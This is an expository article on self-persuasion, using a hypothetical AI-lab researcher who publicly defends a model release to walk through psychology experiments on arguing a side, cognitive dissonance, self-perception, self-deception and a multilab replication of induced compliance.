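# Self-persuasion from publicly defending an employer's position

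## What does it mean to persuade oneself by defending an employer?

Self-persuasion is a change in a person's belief or attitude that comes from arguing for a position rather than hearing someone else do so. The psychologist Timothy Wilson, in *Self Persuasion via Self Reflection*, describes people who come to believe what they say, even when it conflicts with what they thought before. Psychologists have studied the effect in laboratories since at least the 1950s, usually by having people argue a side that the experimenter picked. The effect may also occur in people who argue a side because they work for it, such as lawyers, lobbyists, press officers, and researchers at AI labs (companies that develop frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) who explain their employer's decisions in public.

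Suppose a researcher named Hanna works at such a lab, which is about to release a new model. She thinks the safety testing was too short and puts the chance that the release is the right decision at 40%. The lab releases the model anyway. A month later, a podcast host asks her why the lab went ahead, and she gives the best account she can, having spent a weekend preparing it. A year later, she puts the chance that the release was the right decision at 65%.

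Only the part of the 25-point rise, if any, that was caused by preparing and giving that account is self-persuasion. Researchers care who produced the arguments because it seems to affect the result. In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment in which some people received arguments for a rule, some generated their own, and some did both. All these groups obeyed the rule more than a control group did, but only people who had generated arguments themselves rated the rule as more important than the control group did.

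### Other ways to get from 40% to 65%

Hanna may simply have learned good reasons to change her view. A year without serious misuse of the model is evidence in favor of the release, and a sensible person would take it into account. While preparing for the podcast, she may also have read test results she had not seen before.

Her colleagues may have persuaded her. She has lunch with people who favoured the release, and being won over by a year of their arguments would be ordinary persuasion by others, whether or not she had gone on the podcast.

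Or she may not have changed her mind at all. She is on record defending the release and her manager may hear what she says, so she may say 65% while privately still thinking 40%. Publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure is called preference falsification.

Perhaps her doubts were already fading before anyone suggested a podcast, and that is why she agreed to go on it.

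An observer who looks at the whole lab also has to account for doubters leaving. Suppose ten researchers worked on the model, five at 30% and five at 70%, for an average of 50%. If three of those at 30% quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 59%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

None of this is specific to AI labs. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), an experimental paper on political beliefs, points out that a snapshot of two people disagreeing can't show whether they started with different beliefs, got their news from different places, or distort the news to different degrees. Following people over time doesn't fully solve this, because rational learning and motivated learning (learning bent towards a conclusion the person wants) often look alike from outside, as Little and Nunnari note in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. Watching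 Hanna closely for a year would probably not show which kind of learning she had been doing.

### Why experimenters toss a coin

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two hundred researchers like Hanna will defend the release and which will attack it. On average, the two groups start with the same doubts, colleagues and news, and the toss gives them no evidence about whether the release was right. If the defenders think better of the release than the attackers do after preparing their cases, and the gap is too big to be luck, then the assigned side caused it. If the experimenter asks them that same afternoon, resignations can't explain the gap either, because nobody has had time to resign.

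Random assignment works only if the participants know that a coin toss decided their side. When a manager picks Hanna to defend a release, she can reasonably take the choice as a hint that the case for it is good. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, describe the same problem in experiments where the experimenter assigns sides without explaining how, since participants may think they got their side because it is the sound one. Announcing the toss solves this problem but can create another, because participants may guess what the study is about and act as they think the experimenter wants. Schwardmann and his co-authors avoided this by studying debating competitions, where a public draw for sides is normal. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, warn that the standard designs in that field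 often undermine the causal conclusions people draw from them, so randomizing part of a study doesn't by itself guarantee that its causal conclusions are sound.

Little and Nunnari randomise differently and test whether the order of information matters. Someone who updates correctly should reach the same belief whatever order they learn the facts in. If Hanna would interpret the same test results more favourably after learning that she must defend the release than before, something other than the results is influencing her judgement.

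A coin toss does nothing about people who merely say what their side requires. For that, experimenters pay for accuracy. In the debating study, a debater reported a probability *r* (from 0 to 100) that some checkable statement was true, and won a cash prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Suppose a debater privately thinks a statement is 70% likely. If she reports 70, her overall chance of the prize is 79%. If she reports 90 to help her side, it drops to 75%. Honesty pays, at least on paper; the authors acknowledge that economists still argue about whether such rules work as intended in practice.

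Experiments of this kind can establish that arguing for a position shifts people's views, and roughly how far it shifted the participants' views. But as far as anyone knows, labs don't randomly choose who goes on podcasts, so these experiments can't establish how many of Hanna's 25 points came from the podcast.

### What the studies measure

"She changed her mind" can mean several things, and different studies measure different ones.

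- **Attitude** is how favourably a person judges something. Does Hanna think the release was a good decision?
- **Factual belief** is what she takes to be true about a matter one could check, such as whether outside users reported more than ten serious faults in the first month.
- **Confidence** is how sure she is of her view or, in some studies, how strong she thinks the case for one side is.
- **Memory** is what she recalls, whether of the test results or of her own earlier doubts.

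Schwardmann and his co-authors measured three of these separately. For factual belief, they asked debaters how likely it was that certain statements were true, where the truth of each would help one side. For confidence, they asked how likely the teams arguing for the motion were to win in the other rooms, leaving out the debater's own debate so that her opinion of her own skill would not affect the answer. For attitude, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Across debate topics, a large shift on one measure mostly did not go with a large shift on another. The three correlations lay between 0.04 and 0.15, and none was distinguishable from zero. A finding about what Hanna believes the test results were therefore cannot substitute for a finding about whether she approves of the release.

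Asking Hanna may not settle whether the podcast changed her mind, because she has to recall what she used to think. If that memory has shifted along with her opinion, she will sincerely report that she always thought more or less what she thinks now. A record of her views from before the podcast is much better evidence than her account afterwards.

Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into a standardised effect, written *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If defenders of the release rate it 58 out of 100 on average and attackers rate it 52, the gap is 6 points. With a standard deviation of 24 points, *d* is 6/24, or 0.25. If the ratings were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 6, the same gap would give a *d* of 1.

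By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If you draw one defender and one attacker at random, the defender's rating is higher half the time when there is no effect. With bell-shaped scores, the defender's rating is higher about 57 times in 100 for a *d* of 0.25 and about 71 for 0.8. For comparison, the debaters' factual beliefs differed by 0.26 just before they spoke.

Such numbers don't carry over directly to a lab, because *d* in this example compares two groups who argued opposite sides. If both groups started at 55, each moved only 3 points, and comparing defenders with people who argued nothing would give a *d* of about 0.125. Most people who speak publicly about a lab's release are presumably defending it, so the smaller figure is closer to the relevant one.

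### Arguing against one's own view, and for it

Counterattitudinal advocacy is arguing for a position one does not hold, and proattitudinal advocacy is arguing for one that one does. Counterattitudinal advocacy is convenient for experimenters because they can easily spot when a person moves towards a view they used to reject.

Hanna, at 40%, leans slightly against the release, so on that narrow question her podcast answer is counterattitudinal. But she chose to work at the lab, and she may well believe that the technology is worth building, that her colleagues are careful and that a cautious company should be among the leaders. In an hour's conversation, she will mostly say things she already thinks, apart from her defense of the release.

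Proattitudinal advocacy is probably the more common case among lab staff generally. People tend to choose employers whose aims they can accept, and an employer has little reason to put forward someone who disagrees with it. Research on who volunteers to argue is consistent with this. *Belief in the immutability of attitudes both increases and decreases advocacy* (2016) reports that people who are more certain of an attitude are generally more willing to try to persuade others. Zunick, Teeny and Fazio found that the more an attitude defined a person, the more that person intended to speak up for it unprompted. Such self-defining attitudes also tended to be extreme and free of ambivalence. Both findings concern people in general, so applying them to AI researchers is an inference.

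In *Self-Generated Persuasion*, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) had people produce arguments aimed either at themselves or at somebody else. People who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at themselves. People who argued for a position they already held persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at another person. Briñol et al. attributed this to effort, since people worked harder when they expected persuasion to be harder. A podcast is argument aimed at other people, so by this result it is a relatively effective way for a researcher who already agrees with her lab to persuade herself further. Her view would grow stronger, say from 70% to 80%, without a reversal that might make her or her listeners wonder about the cause.

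### When the change is a mistake

Self-persuasion need not be an error. Preparing a case is a kind of research, and Hanna may find something. For people who argue the other side, the effect can even be healthy. Greenwald (1969), in *The open-mindedness of the counterattitudinal role player*, already treated it under that heading, and *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* calls generating arguments against one's own view a powerful way to open people up to alternatives. (Oddly, in the three experiments reported there, with 2,734 participants, the exercise worked less well when people first imagined themselves as someone who held the opposing view.)

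Hanna is looking for reasons on only one side, which changes how much weight she should give to any she finds. Suppose a weekend of searching would turn up a strong argument for the release 90% of the time if the release was right, and 70% of the time if it was wrong, because clever people can usually find something. She starts out 40% confident that it was right. If she finds a strong argument, she should move to 46%. If she doesn't, she should drop to 18%, because failing to find one is also evidence. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is still 40%. Honest one-sided research can make one person more or less confident, but as long as people judge those odds correctly, it cannot move a large group, on average, towards the side they happened to research.

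Now suppose she forgets how she found the argument and assumes it would have turned up only 30% of the time if the release was wrong. Her confidence that the release was right then rises to 67% on the same evidence. Her mistake is to change her belief more than the evidence warrants, given how she looked for it.

The debaters seem to have done something similar. During preparation they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that they failed to correct for this when they judged the question. The researchers leave open whether the debaters did not know how to correct for it or did not want to. People may be especially bad at correcting for ideas that come from their own minds. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, cites earlier work in which people noticed and corrected such information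 less. The debaters were also somewhat less accurate than the adjudicators, who had no side. The adjudicators' answers to the factual questions gave them a 69% chance of the prize, against about 65% for the debaters. That gap is small, and some of it may reflect the adjudicators' greater experience.

This standard is looser than self-deception. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, the philosopher Alfred Mele sets out conditions under which a person deceives herself: the belief is false, she treated the evidence in a biased way, that bias led to the belief in the normal way rather than by a fluke, and the evidence she had favoured the opposite conclusion. Hanna could fail to meet most of these and still have made a mistake. The release may have been right, and the evidence may even favour that conclusion, but she is still mistaken if the evidence supports 46% or 55% and not the 65% she now reports.

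## Why would arguing for a position change the arguer's mind?

The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had noticed that debaters often came to agree with a side they had first opposed. In 1954, they tested whether speaking for a position persuades people more than silently taking in the same arguments. Joseph's *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* describes the experiment. About a month beforehand, participants estimated how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. In the experiment, some argued aloud for a particular answer, while others received the same arguments without speaking.

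The speakers changed their estimates about cinemas and meat significantly more than the silent group did. Both groups changed their estimates about the cold cure by roughly the same amount, although speakers who changed theirs tended to be more confident in the new ones.

Speakers and listeners had the same material, so the arguments alone can't explain why the speakers changed their minds more. A speaker also says the words, says them to other people, and may have to think of something to say. King and Janis tried to separate these factors in 1956. According to the summary of the two studies in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), people who had to improvise a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who only heard the speech, and more than people who read a prepared speech and concentrated on their delivery. If saying the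 words were enough, the readers should have changed their minds just as much. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case in their heads and coming up with new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith considered the evidence for that explanation inconclusive.

The advantage of improvising is also less reliable than these studies suggest. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, found in two experiments, one with speeches and one with letters, that improvisers generally changed their attitudes no more than readers did. The improvisers also tended to come up with more objections than the readers, although Little had suspected that building a case would leave them no attention for objecting to it. Improvising changed attitudes more than reading only in the letter experiment, and only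 among people told to look for counterarguments. So producing one's own arguments probably helps in some conditions, but it isn't clear which ones. Little also reviewed the explanations available at the time and concluded that none fitted all the data.

### Searching on one side and forgetting to correct for it

The simplest explanation is that arguers look for reasons on only one side and later forget to allow for how one-sided their search was. Hanna risks this mistake after her weekend of preparation.

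Greenwald lists two further reasons why people might find their own arguments more persuasive than someone else's. They may accept an idea more readily if they think it came from themselves, and they can tailor a case to their own beliefs in a way that nobody else can. If Hanna's main worry is that testing was too short, she will look for an answer to that worry, whereas a press office statement might deal mostly with something that never bothered her.

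The numbers below are invented, but they show how the error works. Suppose that Hanna starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each argument for the release multiplies the odds that it was right by 1.2, and each argument against divides them by 1.2. (An argument deserves that weight if, say, she would come across it 60% of the time when the release was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong.) She finds four arguments for and three against, so her odds become

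1.2⁴ / 1.2³ = 1.2

which is a probability of 54.5%. Her colleague Tomas also starts at 50% but has to prepare the case against. He finds three arguments for and four against, and ends at 45.5%. They now disagree by nine points, although they started in the same place and gave every argument the same weight.

To correct for this, Hanna has to estimate what her search would have found if the question had been evenly balanced. Suppose she spent four hours looking for arguments in favour and three looking for arguments against, and that an hour's search on a balanced question usually yields one argument. She should then expect to find four arguments in favour and three against. Since that is what she found, the extra argument in favour isn't evidence about the release, and she should go back to 50%, as should Tomas by the same reasoning.

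Even after the correction, Hanna should sometimes change her confidence. If she had found five arguments for and three against, she would have one more argument for than her search explains, and she should move to 54.5%, rather than the 59% she would reach without the correction. If the extra hour had produced nothing, leaving her with three on each side, she should drop to 45.5% even though the counts are level.

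Hanna and Tomas could also combine their lists. If they found entirely different arguments, they have seven on each side. If Tomas's three arguments for the release are all on Hanna's list, and her three against are all on his, they have four on each side. Either way they end at 50%, without having to work out how lopsided the original search was.

A surplus of one argument is close to what Schwardmann and colleagues counted among debaters. A single surplus has little effect, but repeated ones could add up. If Hanna prepares for five appearances, finds one new surplus argument each time and never corrects for it, she ends at 71%. In practice she would presumably repeat many of her arguments, which should slow the shift, provided she doesn't count the same argument twice.

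One-sided thinking may start as soon as people know which side they will argue. In Greenwald's main experiment, 50 students first said whether college education should be general or specialised. They then learned from a booklet which side they would have to write for. Next, they judged whether ten short arguments were valid and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education. The experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay. Even so, among students who had originally favoured general education, those expecting to write for specialised education scored 3.3 points higher than those expecting to write for general education. Among students who had originally favoured specialised education, the gap was 1.0 point.

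Of the ten arguments, students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted those on their side and rejected those on the other, while students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many on each side. Being given the opposing side seems to have offset a bias they already had, which may be why Greenwald called them open-minded. Preparing to defend her lab's position would not offset this bias in a researcher who already agrees with it.

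Some of the students may have guessed what Greenwald was looking for. He suspected this had happened in a preliminary experiment, so he rewrote the instructions to ask for objective judgement. The effect on judgements became weaker but didn't disappear.

### Relieving the discomfort of having said it

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs and actions conflict. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory in 1957, and he and Carlsmith applied it to someone who privately believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. She can't take back what she said, but she can end the conflict by changing what she believes.

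How much pressure she feels to do so depends on what else explains her statement. Festinger and Carlsmith write *D* for the sum of everything that conflicts with the statement and *C* for everything that fits with it, including rewards, threats and other good reasons for making it. They suggest that total dissonance depends on

*D* / (*D* + *C*)

Suppose Hanna's doubts about the release have a weight of 4. If she defended it only because a colleague asked nicely, *C* might be 1, making the ratio 0.8. If she did it for a large bonus and on her manager's orders, *C* might be 12, making the ratio 0.25. Nobody knows how to measure these weights, so the formula is useful mainly for predicting the direction of the effect. People should change their minds most when the inducement was just enough to get them to speak, which is called insufficient justification. With any smaller inducement, they would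 have refused, so they would have had no statement to reconcile with their doubts.

Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty to praise a dull task, and they reported more opinion change in those who got one dollar. According to them, Kelman had reasoned in 1953 that a bigger reward for making a statement should produce more change. In his data, the larger reward went with less change, but it also led more people to make the statement, so the groups who complied weren't comparable.

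People can also relieve the discomfort without changing their opinion. Festinger and Carlsmith had told their participants that their statements were needed for the study, so a participant could feel better by deciding that the study was scientifically important. Similarly, Hanna could decide that it's valuable for labs to explain their decisions in public, even poor ones. That would make her more comfortable with having gone on the podcast without easing her doubts about the release.

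The theory also doesn't apply to lab employees who already agree with the position they defend. If Hanna already thinks the release was right, saying so doesn't conflict with her beliefs, so she has no dissonance to relieve.

### Inferring one's view from what one said

Daryl Bem, another social psychologist, proposed an explanation in the 1960s that doesn't involve discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often don't have a clear attitude already in mind. When someone asks what they think, they work it out partly from what they have done and the circumstances, much as a stranger would.

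Suppose Hanna has never decided what she thinks of the release, and a friend asks her. She remembers that she chose to spend an hour defending it on a podcast for no extra pay. A listener who knew this would conclude that she probably approves of the release, and she draws the same conclusion about herself. If she had received a large bonus for the interview, the listener would attribute her words to the money, and she might too.

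Bem's theory therefore makes the same prediction about pay as dissonance theory, so the two are hard to tell apart with experiments that vary only the reward. They differ over whether people feel uncomfortable while changing their minds, and over who should be affected. Self-perception should work best on people whose view was vague to begin with, including those who leaned slightly towards the side they defended. Someone who knows she opposed the release doesn't need to infer her view from what she said on the podcast.

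Greenwald's results are hard to explain by self-perception alone. His students' opinions differed according to the side they expected to argue, before they had argued anything. They had hardly any behaviour to draw conclusions from, and the booklet had told them that the choice of side was arbitrary. The debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied had also shifted before they spoke. Self-perception might still contribute afterwards, but in both cases the change had begun without it.

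### Believing it in order to be believed

The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, a theory he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out at length in 2011. Listeners watch a speaker's face, voice and manner for signs that she is lying or claiming more confidence than she has. A speaker who believes what she is saying has nothing to hide, so she is more likely to persuade them. On this account, people who could come to believe convenient things did better over many generations than people who couldn't.

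Trivers's theory of self-deception doesn't require Hanna to intend to deceive herself. She could simply stop looking once she has found enough to feel confident, and never wonder why she stopped there. This avoids an apparent paradox raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its entry *Self-Deception* asks how a person can intend to deceive herself without defeating her own plan, since she would know what she was doing.

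In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in a Munich laboratory. They gave 288 people ten minutes to work on 15 puzzles from an intelligence test and assigned them at random to groups of four. After the test, they told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing other people, playing employers, that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be among the top two in their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

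The test was over by then, so expecting to persuade someone couldn't affect anyone's score or tell them how well they had done. But those who expected to persuade put their chances of being in the top two of their group of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others (*d* = 0.23). Both sets of people were overconfident on average, since only half of them could be in the top two. The difference is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level if one leaves out a single uninformed person who had put their chances at 5%. A follow-up experiment with 400 people makes the difference more credible, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (*d* = 0.32).

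The researchers then tested whether confidence helps. They showed each contestant a coloured ball as feedback on the test, and the colour was right three times out of four. Some contestants therefore got good or bad news by luck, which changed their confidence for a reason unrelated to their ability or charm. Each contestant then met four employers face to face, one at a time, and told each in a single sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Every extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by about 0.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Most of this effect remained when the researchers held constant the number that contestants said aloud, so employers were probably also responding to how they said it.

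In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, which should have made genuine confidence more valuable. These employers didn't seem to respond to contestants' confidence at all. But by chance, very few contestants in those sessions had received misleading feedback, and the researchers consider the data hard to interpret.

In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for other motives and found no evidence that people had become more confident to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy the prospect of a good result, or to seem consistent to the experimenter. They did find what they call suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive. In the debating study, debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they drew got higher scores, which also supports this explanation.

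It is uncertain how far this extends to Hanna, because she would be judging her employer's decision. The participants in Munich were judging their own intelligence, which most people are happy to think well of anyway.

### Do speakers gain anything from believing themselves?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber published a rival account, the argumentative theory, in the same year as von Hippel and Trivers. It holds that human reasoning is shaped by the need to produce arguments that persuade other people. This would explain why people are good at finding support for whatever they are defending, and why one-sided search comes so naturally to them. On this account, they persuade themselves only as a by-product.

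The main disagreement is over whether the change of belief benefits the speaker. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory implies that Hanna's opinion would shift because she is more convincing when she believes what she says. If Mercier and Sperber are right, it is her arguments that persuade others, and the change in her own opinion is a side effect.

One could test this by having people write anonymous arguments for readers who will never see or hear them. A writer's sincerity would matter much less there, so self-deception should be weaker, whereas the by-product should be about as strong as ever. The Munich experiment comes close to the reverse case. The contestants had no arguments to make, only a number to say, and those who expected to say it became more confident anyway. That seems to favour von Hippel and Trivers, although the contestants may have gone back over the test in their heads,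 looking for signs that they had done well. Debating competitions can't settle the matter, because a debater needs both good arguments and a convincing manner. (A listener's reaction might also matter in a way that neither theory covers, if agreement from another person makes a view feel true.)

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be right at once, and a single podcast could trigger all the processes they describe. Greenwald warned that his results didn't count against the alternatives.

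It still matters whether dissonance or one-sided search has the larger effect. If dissonance does, a high salary gives Hanna some protection, because she has an obvious reason for having said what she said. If one-sided search does, her salary doesn't protect her, and a lab that gives her a week and two assistants to prepare could make the problem worse. A script from the press office would spare her the search, but if she disagrees with it, she would still have said something she doesn't believe, so dissonance could still arise.

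The table shows what each explanation implies, all else being equal. The argumentative theory has no row of its own because it has the same implications as one-sided search on these points.

| Explanation | Free choice to speak | Higher pay | Reading scripted lines | Discomfort | Already agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided search without correction | Makes little difference | More change if it buys more preparation, otherwise no effect | Little change beyond what the script's arguments would cause in any reader | Not needed | View grows stronger |
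| Cognitive dissonance | More change if she felt free to refuse | Less change | Change still possible if she disagrees with the lines | Needed, and relieving it another way reduces the change | No change |
| Self-perception | More change if she felt free to refuse | Less change | Little change if she knows that the script explains her words | Not needed | View grows stronger, mainly if it was vague |
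| Self-deception to convince others | Makes little difference | More change if the pay depends on convincing people | Change still possible if she has to seem sincere | Not needed | View grows stronger if she wasn't yet confident enough to convince |

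## Do the classic experiments on arguing against one's own view hold up?

Cognitive dissonance and self-perception both predict that Hanna will change her mind more if she felt free to turn the podcast down. Psychologists have been testing that prediction since the 1960s with a method called induced compliance, in which they get people to argue against their own view and then measure what those people think. They usually ask students to write a short essay. For example, an experimenter tells students that their university is considering raising tuition fees, which nearly all of them oppose, and that a committee would like to see arguments in favour. The students write some arguments and then rate how much they support the rise.

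The experimenter reminds some students that they may refuse and tells the others to start writing. According to dissonance theory, the students who agreed freely should change their attitudes more, because an order, like a large payment, explains why a student wrote the essay.

Festinger and Carlsmith had varied pay, but researchers later varied choice instead, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance*. From the early 1960s, leading dissonance researchers argued that people change their attitudes only if they feel they chose to act, and they used choice to separate dissonance from rival explanations. One rival explanation is that students persuade themselves with the arguments they come up with, in which case it shouldn't much matter whether anyone made them write. Later experiments cast doubt on some of the other conditions researchers had added to the theory,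 such as the requirement that the act have bad consequences, but choice remained central.

### Small experiments with large effects

Croyle and Cooper ran one of the more careful versions in 1983. They recruited 30 students who had opposed a campus alcohol ban in a questionnaire one to three weeks earlier. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after a reminder that they could refuse, and ten wrote in favour because the experimenter told them to. The other ten freely wrote against it, which was already their view.

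The students who had freely argued for the ban moved towards it more than the others. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, calculate the effect as a *d* of 2.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.40 to 3.37. That is unusually large for a psychological intervention lasting a few minutes. If 2.40 were the true size, a student picked at random from the first group would have moved further than one picked from the others about 95 times in 100.

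Averages over many experiments are lower but still substantial. Kenworthy and colleagues put the effect of induced compliance at 0.81 in a 2011 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results). Kim and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis works out at 0.51. For comparison, Vaidis and colleagues cite estimates of 0.30 and 0.43 for the typical effect in social psychology.

A meta-analysis is only as reliable as the experiments it pools, and most of these were very small. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found 104 studies that used the essay task and varied how much choice participants had. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43.

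With 13 or 14 people per group, a difference between two groups has to be about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true effect is 0.2, most experiments of that size will find nothing significant, and the few that do will, by luck, report an effect of roughly 0.8 or more. If journals mainly publish those few, the average published effect will be large. Sleegers and colleagues infer that researchers left many failed experiments unpublished, although nobody can count them. Such failures would be easier to trace if the earlier experimenters had registered their plans in advance, but none of them did.

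Experimenters also commonly left out students who refused to write the essay or who included arguments for their own side. These students could make up around 20% of an essay group. Those with the strongest opinions are probably the most likely to do either, so leaving them out raises the group's average even if nobody has changed their mind, just as the average at Hanna's lab rose when the doubters quit.

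### The test in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues repeated Croyle and Cooper's experiment on a far larger scale, with some changes. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Other experts reviewed and approved the design before anyone collected data. At 37 of the laboratories, students gave their opinions of several university policies, usually online, at least a week before the experiment.

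On arrival, the students read that a university committee was looking into a substantial tuition increase. (Two laboratories used harder exams or 6 a.m. classes instead.) The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Students in the free-choice group heard that taking part was completely up to them, agreed aloud, and signed a form. The researchers just told the instructed group to begin. Both groups then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of the increase, and they believed the committee would read what they wrote. Students in the neutral group also had a free choice, but they wrote about other topics that future committees should look into.

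The researchers excluded students who were about to leave their university, students who had worked out the purpose of the study, and interrupted sessions. They also dropped one laboratory where too many students refused to write, which left 3,822 people. The table gives their average answers on scales from 1 to 9, where a higher attitude score means more support for the policy. The change column covers only students who answered both times, so the columns don't add up exactly.

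| Group | Felt free to refuse | Attitude before | Attitude after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay in favour, free choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Essay in favour, instructed | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Neutral topic, free choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

As intended, students who were reminded that they had a choice felt about two points freer to refuse than those who weren't (*d* = 0.77). But the reminder made no difference to their attitudes. After the essay, the free-choice group was very slightly less favourable than the instructed group (*d* = −0.03, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). An effect of choice anywhere near 0.51 is therefore very unlikely with this procedure.

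Students who had freely written for the increase ended up more favourable to it than students who had freely written about something else (*d* = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). But those who wrote for it still strongly disliked the policy on average, though slightly less than before, with a mean score of 2.60 out of 9.

The neutral group also became more favourable, by 0.47 points, without writing in favour of the policy. If Vaidis and colleagues had only compared the essay writers' views before and after, they would have credited the essay with a full point. Subtracting the neutral group's change leaves about half a point. Nobody knows why the neutral group moved. Reading that a committee was seriously considering the policy may have made it seem more reasonable, or students may answer differently in a laboratory than at home.

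The same subtraction applies to Hanna. If colleagues who never spoke in public became 12 points more confident about the release over the same year, the natural estimate of the podcast's effect on her is 13 points rather than 25.

Both results held up under different analyses. Vaidis and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a four-question measure of attitude and got almost the same figures. Like earlier researchers, they also tried excluding students who hadn't followed the essay instructions. The effect of choice stayed close to zero, and the gap between essay writers and the neutral group rose from 0.26 to 0.31. Chance could explain the differences between laboratories.

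### What moved the essay writers?

Arguing for a side did shift these students' views. For someone in Hanna's position, that matters more than the role of free choice, which is mainly a question about dissonance theory. The students who were told to write shifted about as much as the others, so a researcher can't assume her judgement is safe just because her manager told her to do the interview.

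The 0.26 also comes from comparing people who argued for something with people who didn't argue about it, so unlike the debaters' 0.26, it doesn't need to be halved before it is applied to someone like Hanna.

Instead of persuading themselves, the students may have guessed that they were supposed to become more favorable to the increase, which psychologists call a demand effect. To guard against this, Vaidis and colleagues asked students at the end what they thought the study was about, and raters identified 411 who had worked it out. Experimenters also didn't know whether a student in a free-choice group was writing for the increase or about something else, so they couldn't influence those groups differently. But a student who has just written three paragraphs for a policy, and immediately has to say whether she supports it, may suspect that one answer would be more welcome, even if she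 can't name the theory being tested. This could explain some of the half point, and the design doesn't rule it out.

Students might also have given higher ratings to avoid looking inconsistent, without changing their private views. If that were the main cause, we would expect higher ratings from students who had agreed aloud and signed a form than from students who had followed an instruction, but the two groups' ratings were practically identical. This counts only somewhat against the explanation, because people who write under instruction may also want to look consistent. Paying for honest answers, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with factual questions, wouldn't help here because there is no correct attitude to tuition fees.

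The experiment's main weakness is that the essay writers may have changed their views merely by thinking about the topic. The neutral group read about the tuition increase but then spent their five minutes on something else, so the essay writers thought about tuition for longer as well as from one side. A group that spent five minutes listing arguments on both sides would have helped to separate the two effects. But it isn't obvious why more thinking alone would make students like a fee increase, since people who already oppose something seem at least as likely to think of new objections. Greenwald's students also all judged the same ten arguments, yet their opinions still differed according to the side they expected to defend, which suggests that the side matters as well as the thinking.

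Arguing for the fee increase probably caused at least part of the shift, though some students may have had good reason to soften their opposition once they considered what the money could pay for.

### Discomfort without the expected effect

Dissonance might still explain the shift, even if choice doesn't matter. Festinger's original idea was about inconsistency, and all the essay writers had written something inconsistent with their views. On a five-point scale of how conflicted they had felt, the free-choice writers averaged 2.61 and the instructed writers 2.66, compared with 1.89 in the neutral group. Both the free-choice and instructed writers also reported somewhat more discomfort than the neutral group. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of the essay "tends to support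 the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory".

But if people changed their attitudes to relieve discomfort, holding discomfort constant statistically should shrink the gap in attitude between the essay writers and the neutral group. Vaidis and colleagues tested this on the two groups with a free choice. The gap grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 when they held discomfort constant, and to 0.63 when they held feelings of conflict constant instead. Among the free-choice essay writers, those who had felt worse were also less favourable to the policy.

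The students who most disliked the increase may simply have found the essay most unpleasant and changed their attitudes least. An interpretation more favourable to dissonance theory is that students who changed their minds may have relieved their discomfort before they rated their feelings, because they gave their attitudes first. The researchers hadn't designed the experiment to study feelings and are cautious about this analysis. It doesn't refute dissonance theory, but it doesn't support the claim that discomfort drove the change.

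Vaidis and colleagues also argue that the discomfort counts against self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort. That doesn't seem to follow, because writing in favour of something you dislike can be unpleasant even if the unpleasantness isn't what changes your mind. The lack of an effect of choice is better evidence against the theory, which predicts more change in students who volunteered.

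One-sided search fits the results most easily because it predicts a shift of about the same size in both essay groups, whether or not anyone felt uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been convinced by the reasons they came up with. Raters scored how persuasive each essay was, but the researchers left those scores for later analysis. If one-sided search is right, students who found better arguments should have changed their views more, although students who were more sympathetic from the start might also have written better essays.

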